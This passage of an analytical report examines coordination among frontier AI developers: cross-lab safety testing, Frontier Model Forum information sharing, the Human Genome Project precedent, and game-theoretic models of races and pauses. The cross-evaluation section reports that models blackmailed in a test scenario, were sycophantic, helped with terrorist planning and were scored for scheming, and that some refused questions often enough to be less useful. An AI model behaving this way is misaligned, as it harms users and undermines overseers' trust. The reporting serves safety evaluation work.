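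In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" and gave his personal view that AGI had arrived. If he is right, OpenAI reached AGI without having to step aside. But techtrenches.dev's *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* objects that the launch materials didn't show how Astra meets the Charter's definition, so on a strict reading the promise to step aside could still apply. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise, and a rival would be unwise to plan around it, since OpenAI's chief executive left it out when he restated the company's principles.

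### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and a Claude model then graded the tested model's behavior. The researchers found no model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, did as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse. In simulations, models gave detailed help with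 planning terrorist attacks and shopping for nuclear materials, often after a simple request. All the models except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In a separate test designed to tempt models into blackmail, o3 resorted to blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%.

OpenAI (2025) found that the two Claude models were the best of the group at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On questions meant to expose made-up facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided some errors but made them less useful. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

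Neither company presented this as a precise ranking. Anthropic, for example, ran many tests through software built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of the conversations, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar.

The exercise deliberately duplicated work, since two teams examined the same models with different tests. The more the two companies' tests tend to miss the same problems, the less the exercise added. OpenAI reported that most of the weaknesses Anthropic found matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, which suggests a fairly high overlap in what the tests miss. But some of Anthropic's scenarios, including tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders, covered areas that OpenAI described as less conventional.

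Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. This would save other developers the work of building their own tests, but if everyone used the same tests, their checks would share the same blind spots.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, September 2026) reported that a deal for the companies to probe each other's models had reached the contracts stage before they dropped it. The account is second-hand, but it fits *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026), which describes a deep schism between the two companies that has fed a race towards more powerful models.

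### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, runs a more regular exchange. Meserole (2026), its executive director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

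Under the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members can tell each other about flaws in their models, such as a new jailbreak, and about threats, such as a group trying to steal model weights. They can also report "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or hacking. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop common test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership.

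Sharing safety findings is a good way to avoid duplicating work. If Alder finds a jailbreak that also works on Birch's model, Birch gains nothing by waiting to discover it independently. Sharing a report about a dangerous capability is more awkward, because it warns Birch but also reveals how far Alder has got. That may be one reason the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for clearer protections for companies that share.

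The evidence that the exchange works comes almost entirely from the Forum. It hasn't published the full agreement or said how many reports members have made, and *The Progress Update* doesn't give an example of a harm that sharing prevented. A comment in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that outsiders can't tell how the Forum enforces the agreement, "if at all". Its writer still sees promise in private channels, because company lawyers might approve sharing sensitive safety research with rivals even if they wouldn't approve publishing it.

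Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to share the work of writing safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the three hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### One project for everyone

The most complete way to end duplication is to allow only one project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that member states fund a single international institution to develop advanced AI, share its benefits and ban all other advanced AI development. Companies could still build narrower systems. The institution would put safety first and keep its work highly secure, and without rivals it could in principle take as long as it needed. The proposal does not address whether governments could be persuaded to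 accept such a ban.

The main objection is concentration of power. Whoever controlled the only project would control the most capable AI in the world, and no competitor could offer an alternative or expose its mistakes. Altman made a general version of this argument in his April principles, where he favored spreading control of superintelligence widely over leaving it with a few companies. He has a stake in the question, since he runs one of the companies that an exclusive project would shut out. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), who have no such stake, tentatively opposed merging the Western projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, largely because it would concentrate power. An international project could spread that power among its member states, but they would still need a way to stop its managers or the host country from taking control.

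A single project also gives up the protection of independent attempts. It could set up rival internal teams, but they would share leadership and probably many assumptions, so their failures would be more correlated than those of separate organisations.

A single project could also emerge without anyone agreeing to it. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees in October 2026 about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single company "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. This would end duplication, but nobody else would have a say in how that company used its position.

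### The Human Genome Project

The most complete precedent for dividing a large scientific task is the Human Genome Project. It began in October 1990, when the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health set out to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, became the other main funder. Twenty centres in six countries did the sequencing.

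Human DNA comes in 24 kinds of chromosome, counting X and Y, so the centres could divide the work by chromosome. The Sanger Centre, near Cambridge, England, took about a third of the genome, including chromosomes 1, 6, 20, 22 and X. Washington University in St. Louis worked on 2, 4 and 7, the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute on 5, 16 and 19, and the French centre Genoscope on 14. A Japanese and German group took chromosome 21. A Chinese group, the last to join, sequenced a piece of chromosome 3 that made up about 1% of the genome.

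At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the leading centres agreed on rules for this division. Each would announce the regions it planned to sequence on a public list and aim to release new stretches of sequence longer than about 1,000 letters within 24 hours. Other centres would soon notice if one claimed a region and did nothing with it. Although the rules were not a treaty, a few funders paid for most of the work and could make compliance a condition of their grants. The centres kept some duplication for checking, with each rechecking samples of the others' finished sequence.

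In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter and the equipment maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for $200 million to $300 million. The public centres were first mapping large fragments of DNA and then sequencing them one at a time, whereas Celera would shred the whole genome at once, read the pieces and have computers fit them together. Venter suggested that the public project could sequence the mouse instead, which would have avoided duplication by leaving the human genome to Celera.

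They refused. Within days, the Wellcome Trust increased its funding so that the Sanger Centre could take on a third of the genome instead of a sixth. The public project then aimed for a rough draft by the end of 2001, and in March 1999 it moved that target up to spring 2000. Celera planned to sell access to its database, and the public scientists feared a private company would control information everyone needed.

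The two sides discussed joining forces. Celera had fast machines and its own data, while the public project had a map that would help anyone assemble the pieces. Francis Collins, who led the American public effort, and several colleagues met Venter and other Celera representatives on 29 December 1999. The talks broke down over who could use the combined data. By the public side's account, Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights for up to five years, but the public scientists would accept no more than one. In early March 2000, the Wellcome Trust released a letter setting out the dispute, which angered Celera and ended the negotiations. On 14 March, President Bill Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for free access to raw genome data, and Celera's share price fell sharply.

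That spring, Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy invited Collins and Venter to his house for private talks. They agreed to announce their drafts together, a much smaller step than a merger. They made the announcement with Clinton at the White House on 26 June 2000, with Blair joining by satellite, though neither side had a finished genome. They published separate papers in February 2001, a day apart and in rival journals. The public project announced its essentially complete sequence in April 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule.

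Competition almost certainly brought the public draft forward, but it didn't produce two independent genomes, because Celera had combined its own data with the public project's. In 2002, leading scientists from the public project argued that Celera's result was therefore not an independent test of its method. Celera's scientists disputed this. If the critics were right, the second attempt added less assurance than it seemed to, because the two results were correlated.

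Celera's restrictions also reduced later research and product development on the genes it sequenced first by about 20% to 30%, even though the public project released the same genes within a couple of years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found this by comparing those genes with genes that were always in the public domain. Avoiding duplicate work by letting one company do it can therefore leave others with less to build on.

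The comparison with AI fails first because rivals can't divide the work on a frontier model the way sequencing centres can divide a genome. A genome has a fixed length, and a centre that finishes chromosome 14 has produced something useful even if chromosome 15 is never finished. Doing half of a training run doesn't produce a usable half of a model, and AI development has no known end point.

Human Genome Project centres published their sequence daily, which helped every centre and let anyone see who was keeping to the plan. The equivalent for AI capability work would be publishing training methods and weights, which would help rivals catch up and could put dangerous abilities in anyone's hands. Frontier developers also have no common funder that could make sharing a condition of funding. Duplicated AI work may also add to the risk if it produces a second dangerous system, whereas sequencing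 a chromosome twice only wastes money.

Safety testing is a better match. Developers could keep a public list of the tests each was building, as the genome centres did with their regions, and share the finished tests privately when publishing them would be dangerous. They would also need to repeat some of the checks. If Birch independently repeated a quarter of Alder's, chosen at random, the share of flaws that got through would fall from 20% to 16%. Repeating the quarter that covers the most dangerous flaws would take no more work and would protect people better.

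## When an agreement without enforcement can hold

Unlike the genome centres, Alder and Birch have no common funder to keep them to a plan, and no court will hold them to an informal agreement. Such an agreement lasts only while it is self-enforcing, meaning that each company would rather keep it than break it, given how the other would respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that is likely.

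### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Each month, Alder and Birch decide whether to hold back or race. The table gives Alder's payoffs, and Birch's mirror them. The numbers are made up, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | R = 3 (joint restraint) | S = 0 (Alder falls behind) |
| Alder races | T = 5 (Alder defects alone) | P = 1 (open race) |

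This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Birch holds back, Alder gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for Alder either way, and the same is true for Birch, so both race and get 1 each. If both had held back, each would have got 3.

If T falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because racing alone is dangerous for the company that does it, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Alder now does best by doing whatever Birch does, so joint restraint and an open race are both stable. To hold back, Alder mainly needs confidence that Birch will too. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks Birch is at least 50% likely to do the same.

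In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when such a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a stag hunt. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them builds AGI first. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival still has a chance x of being first, where x is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is less. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.6, so mutual restraint is stable if c is 2 but not if c is 1.

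In this model, two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, so a country is always better off accelerating if its rival does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results could change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

People who disagree about which game AI developers are playing mostly disagree about the size of c. Axios called the companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their view, if superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race, the race would risk a war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy.

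A company would refuse to slow down alone in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is whether it would stop if it were sure that its rivals had stopped. Anthropic's June pledge is in effect a claim that it would, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to make that claim and then race. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause didn't resolve this uncertainty. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes the labs' inaction to their lack of confidence that others would follow.

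*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the payoffs in the table: both sides gain more from cooperating (a higher R), a company loses less if it cooperates and its rival does not (a higher S), it gains less by exploiting a cooperative rival (a lower T), and an open race is worse for everyone (a lower P). The fifth is trust that the other side will cooperate.

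An agreement to divide safety work is easier to sustain without enforcement than an agreement to delay a product. If one developer, Alder, builds the biology tests and another, Birch, builds the hacking tests, Birch gains almost nothing by secretly building biology tests too. Birch might be tempted to use Alder's tests and skimp on the hacking tests, but that would make its own models less safe. A sequencing agreement that delays a profitable release creates a much larger temptation to cheat.

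### How long a breach can stay hidden

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, Alder may hold back if it expects to face Birch again. Suppose each company holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let d be the weight that Alder puts on next month's payoff compared with this month's. If both companies keep the agreement, Alder's total payoff is

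R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

If Alder cheats and Birch needs L months to find out and respond, Alder gets T for L months and P from then on. Its total is

T(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + P × d^L/(1 − d).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L, which rearranges to

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If d is 0.9, then d^L is about 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven, so restraint can hold with a lag of up to six months. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each month that the contest ends for good, whatever the companies do. Future payoffs then count for less, and d falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In that case d^L is about 0.53 after three months and 0.43 after four, so the longest lag at which restraint can hold falls to three months.

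These limits depend on d, so they aren't estimates of how long real companies could go without checking on each other. A company with a d of 0.9 a month is very impatient, because it gives a payoff a year away only 28% of the weight of an immediate one. With a d of 0.99, the limit would be 68 months. But a company that expects the market to change completely within a year may well have a d as low as 0.9.

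S doesn't appear in the condition because the harm to Birch doesn't change what Alder gains by cheating. That harm does affect whether Birch would sign the agreement.

Whether a sequencing agreement can hold without enforcement depends heavily on the milestone it covers. Because a release is public and a training run isn't, the same two companies could keep an agreement about releases and break one about training.

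### Giving up work instead of waiting

A company that has only delayed a training run still has its chips, staff and plans, and can restart fairly quickly. One that has given up a line of work has to hire people and rebuild what it lost. If that takes M months, its rival can exploit it for L + M months, and the condition becomes

d^(L + M) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs and d = 0.9, the time Alder needs to detect a breach and rebuild still can't exceed six months in total. If rebuilding alone takes six months, Alder would have to detect a breach instantly, and if it takes nine, no amount of monitoring would make the threat strong enough.

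Suppose each company keeps a small team working in the field it gave up, and that this reduces R from 3 to 2.8 and cuts the rebuilding time from six months to two. The right-hand side rises to 0.55, so the total limit falls to five months. Rebuilding takes two of those months, which leaves three to detect a breach. Keeping a little duplication can therefore make the agreement more stable.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent, more like giving up a line of work than pausing it. When each firm can see the other well but not perfectly, each would like to stop second and stops only after confirming that its rival has. If each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both stable outcomes.

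### A prize that ends the contest

The threat of future racing deters cheating only if the developers expect to keep competing. With the payoffs above and a six-month lag before Birch responds to a breach, keeping the agreement is worth 30 to Alder and breaking it is worth 28.7. Suppose six months of secret racing also gives Alder a chance of a prize worth 100 that ends the contest, such as a model that keeps it ahead permanently. A 3% chance would be enough to make cheating the better choice. If Birch could detect and answer the breach within a month, Alder would need about a 20% chance of winning the prize in that month.

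A known end date causes a similar problem. In the last month of a prisoner's dilemma, neither company has future cooperation to lose by racing, so both race. Since both expect this, they also race in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. In a stag hunt, the agreement can survive a known end date because, even in the final month, each company prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too.

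In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive at random in any round. Restraint holds more easily when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development pays well in the meantime. Developers would therefore find it easier to agree on the order of early steps than on the order of the last one. This problem is severe for OpenAI's Charter clause because the clause would take effect when OpenAI had the least time left to respond to a broken promise.

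The main reply is that leads in AI may be partial and short-lived. The top model changes often, and a developer that finishes second may still benefit from what the first one learned. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and lets the size of the winner's advantage vary. Each state can pause, or it can race and accept a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. The harm from losing control is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Suppose the states are evenly matched, there is little technological uncertainty and the winner takes everything. By the paper's formulas, both states then race if the multiple is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. Between those thresholds the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If the loser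 still gets 30% of the value of a safe win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The reply is persuasive for ordinary product releases but weaker for a model that could build its own successors. The rapid turnover of today's models doesn't show that anyone could catch up with such a model.

### When racing endangers the racer

The detection-lag condition treats cheating as a pure gain for Alder until Birch finds out. If secret racing might also destroy Alder, T is lower. Reducing T from 5 to 4 raises the limit on detection lag at d = 0.9 from six months to ten. Once T is no higher than R, Alder has no reason to cheat, no matter how long it could hide the cheating.

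Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled this in more detail. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. Between that and (1 − g)α, they may pace or race. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing isn't. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

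They then assumed each firm could hide its progress until it deployed a model, which is close to what happens during internal deployment. For intermediate risks, they derived the longest lag at which pacing survives. If the discount rate is 3 and the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable lag about seven times as long. At a risk of 1 or above, pacing survives any lag. Their model's time units are abstract, so the ratio between the lags is more informative than their lengths. The model also counts only the firms' lost profits, so firms that cared about harm to anyone else would be easier to restrain. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly concluded that a growing shared risk could create conditions for cooperation.

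The same paper by Fudenberg and Koh offers some support for turn-taking. In part of the intermediate range, two firms can both earn higher profits by taking turns to develop than by pacing together, but capability moves ahead of safety during the turns.

Too much danger can weaken an agreement by making the threat behind it unbelievable. If an open race is worse for Birch than falling behind (P is below S), Birch won't start one to punish Alder, and Alder knows it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leading country would rather keep waiting than answer a breach. Its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

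Gan's main example uses milder risks. A leader and a follower six months behind pause capability research and pay for monitoring that might catch a secret advance in time. In the notation used for Alder and Birch, the payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. The agreement can hold only if the chance of catching a breach in time is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the same ratio as in the detection-lag condition. That threshold is about 32% here and would be 50% with Alder and Birch's payoffs.

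The time available to detect a breach shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power even though they stop improving their models. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that cheats two years later needs only 5.7. Once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, effective monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth, so the agreement lasts until month 18.9. If the leader needs two months to restart its own research, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

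Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Even after overtaking the paused leader, the follower reaches the most advanced stage second, so breaching the agreement benefits it only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The shrinking window is a more robust result than any of the dates. It matters little for a 14-day wait but a great deal for a pause of several years. Non-duplication agreements have a similar problem, because the longer a company has been out of a field, the longer it will need to rebuild.

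Rivals that are close together have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too soon for an agreement to hold at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, but one could hold at half that cost. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they may need especially quick and cheap monitoring.

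### False alarms and forgiveness

Gan assumes that monitoring never accuses anyone wrongly. Suppose instead that each month there is a 5% chance that Birch wrongly concludes that Alder has cheated and races from then on. This has the same effect on the condition as a 5% chance that the contest ends. It lowers d from 0.9 to 0.855 and the limit from six months to four. Even if both companies are honest, there is a 46% chance that a mistake will end the agreement within a year.

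Birch could reduce the damage by racing for only K months and then returning to the agreement. This still deters Alder if

(T − R)(1 − d^L) ≤ (R − P) × d^L × (1 − d^K).

With the original payoffs and d = 0.9, the shortest punishments that work are:

| Time to find and answer a breach | Months of racing needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 |
| 3 months | 5 |
| 6 months | 21 |

Quick detection therefore lets companies punish each other more gently, so they can recover from a mistake. If detection is slow, only a very long punishment is strong enough to deter cheating.

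Short punishments work well in sequencing agreements because Birch can start a delayed run, stop it and go back to waiting. In a non-duplication agreement, Birch may respond to a false alarm by hiring a team to build its own version of Alder's work, and it has little reason to dismiss that team when it learns of the mistake. A better response would be to withhold its own results from Alder until the two companies have settled the dispute.

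Whether punishment helps depends partly on who is punished. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes a race in which a developer that skips safety work avoids the cost of that work and moves faster. If it moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60% of the market in each round. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues used a model of this kind in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) and found that punishing every risk-taker can leave society worse off. Results were better when developers could choose whether to pledge to act safely and only those that broke their pledges were punished. This worked in every scenario they considered for a short race, whether an institution or other developers did the punishing.

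Although the pledges were voluntary, the developers that made them accepted sanctions in advance, so the result doesn't show that pledges work without consequences. The models are also simple, and *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, notes that most of them allow only safe or unsafe development. A pledge to test an AI model before using it fits that choice reasonably well. Non-duplication fits less well, but rivals could still exclude a company from shared results if it promised a set of tests and failed to deliver them.

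### What rivals know about each other

Quick detection requires information, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that some kinds of information make a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

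The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader cuts safety if a rival is close behind. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome, so it has less reason to take the risk.

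The teams play once, have no agreement and learn about capability, whereas a company enforcing an agreement needs to know what its rival is doing. Their case is therefore not an argument against checking whether rivals keep their promises. But an inspection could reveal a rival's capability as well as its conduct. For a sequencing agreement, a safer inspection would show Birch that Alder hasn't started its run without revealing how good Alder's current model is.

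Non-duplication agreements usually require companies to share results, which can reveal how far each has got. Partial sharing might increase the pressure to race, but complete sharing could remove it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing companies that take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without the rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Gan accepts that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. The result assumes an ideal level of sharing that frontier developers are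 unlikely to choose.

### More rivals, and the outsider who never joined

If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement for a year, the chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three companies and 60% with ten. In the same paper, Gan finds that each additional company also gives the others more reason to hurry, since each counts only its own share of the harm. If one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

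Every company that joins a sequencing agreement is another that might act before its turn. In a non-duplication agreement, a new member may also be the only one doing some essential part of the work. If ten developers divide the safety tests and one fails to deliver, all ten have a gap in their testing unless someone else has also done that part.

A developer that never joined an agreement can still damage it. Suppose an outsider takes customers from Alder and Birch while they hold back, which lowers R from 3 to 2.5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. At d = 0.9, the longest lag at which restraint can hold falls from six months to four, or to two if R drops to 2. Alder and Birch would also have to end their own agreement to punish the outsider by racing.

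How long developers can pause without an outsider's agreement depends partly on how far behind the outsider is. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely, because about four-fifths of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. A leader that only slows down can stay ahead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. Alder and Birch could therefore wait a few weeks without Moonshot's agreement, but would probably need it for a long halt.

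Getting a weaker rival to join may be difficult. Suppose the winner would take everything, and one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both took the same approach. Under the formulas in Roussel and colleagues, that state would match a pause regardless of how much harm losing control would do. Its rival would do so only if that harm were at least 3.6 times the value of a safe win, because it sees racing as its only real chance to win. The model covers a single decision by two states, so it leaves out offering the weaker one something in return, such as access to the leader's safety research.

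An outsider is less of a threat to a non-duplication agreement about safety work than to one that divides up products. If Alder and Birch share tests for dangerous capabilities, those tests are just as useful to them when a third developer contributes nothing. But if Alder gives up a product so that Birch can specialise in it, the third developer may take that market from both.

### Lines that are easy to see

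In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they couldn't communicate with each other. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such choices focal points. People settle on them because each expects the others to find them obvious.

He applied the same idea to restraint in war. Enemies can keep to "no gas" more easily than to "some gas", because "some gas" requires them to work out how much, where and against whom. A breach of an obvious limit is also unmistakable, while a small step past an arbitrary limit invites another.

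Clear lines also reduce false alarms, which can help as much as faster detection. In the earlier example, a 5% monthly chance of a mistaken accusation reduced the tolerable lag from six months to four. If a simpler rule cut that chance to 1%, the tolerable lag would return to six months, though only just.

In a sequencing agreement, "no frontier run before 1 January" and "no research use for 14 days" are fairly clear rules. A rule that applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" is much less clear, and two honest companies could read it differently. A perplexity limit of 0.70 is precise, but rivals would have no reason to choose it over 0.71 unless someone proposed it and the others accepted.

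A non-duplication agreement is easier to check if it divides work by whole fields rather than by shares. Birch can recognise a breach if Alder has promised to build no hacking tests at all, but it can't easily tell whether Alder is doing 20% or 30% of the work on them. However, giving up the whole field would leave Alder with nobody who understands hacking tests, so it would need longer to rebuild if Birch broke the agreement. Letting Alder keep a fixed team, say five named researchers who may repeat Birch's tests but not develop new ones, would be a clearer exception than allowing it a share of the work.

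## What AI companies have promised, and how breaches were handled

Suppose Alder and Birch have agreed that neither will release a new model before January, and Birch finds Alder's model on sale in December. This could have happened in four ways.

| Kind of departure | What Alder did | How Birch might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate breach | It knew the date and released early to win customers | Release its own model, or withhold something Alder wants |
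| Disputed reading | It sold the model to 200 companies and argues that "release" meant release to everyone | Settle on a clearer rule before doing anything else |
| Accident | An engineer opened the wrong server to the public | Ask Alder to fix the fault and show that it won't recur |
| Announced exit | It told Birch in October that it no longer felt bound | Plan its own release |

Birch may struggle to tell the first three apart, since a company that cheats can always claim confusion or a mistake. An exit is different because Alder gives up surprise. With two months' notice, Birch can prepare its response before Alder has gained anything, but an exit announced the night before the release is hardly better than a breach.

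All four require a promise. A request, a forecast or a friendly reply to a rival's essay doesn't bind anyone, and many arguments about AI companies' broken promises are about whether the company made a promise at all.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on "all AI labs" to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly. This was a fairly clear rule, since it named a model as the limit and set a minimum length.

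But the letter was a request, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, so they broke no promise by carrying on. Fortune (2023) listed Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture among the more than 1,100 early signatories. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, which looked bad. Its first model came out in November and was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own account, so even he did not go against the letter's request.

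The signatories also tried to hold OpenAI to its statement that "at some point" it might be important for the leading developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. They replied, "That point is now." OpenAI had not specified what would trigger such an agreement, so neither side could prove the other wrong.

Six months later, the Future of Life Institute (2023) pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House, but not to a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

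### Anthropic and the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the best public ones had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and taken most of the public's attention, so Anthropic probably lost something by waiting. Anthropic was explaining a past decision and made no promise about the next one. In the same document, it said it "might prefer" slower AI progress but had to prepare for what it expected to happen.

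Some people close to the company thought it had promised more than that. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that left him with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but sell only the second-best. This would have been a one-sided sequencing rule, with Anthropic always releasing after another developer.

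In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals' best models on many tests. People who remembered the earlier conversations objected. Some employees, when asked privately, said that staying behind the frontier had been a priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. Some people outside the company defended the release, arguing that GPT-4 was already a year old and OpenAI surely had a better model in-house, so Claude 3 was ahead only of publicly available models.

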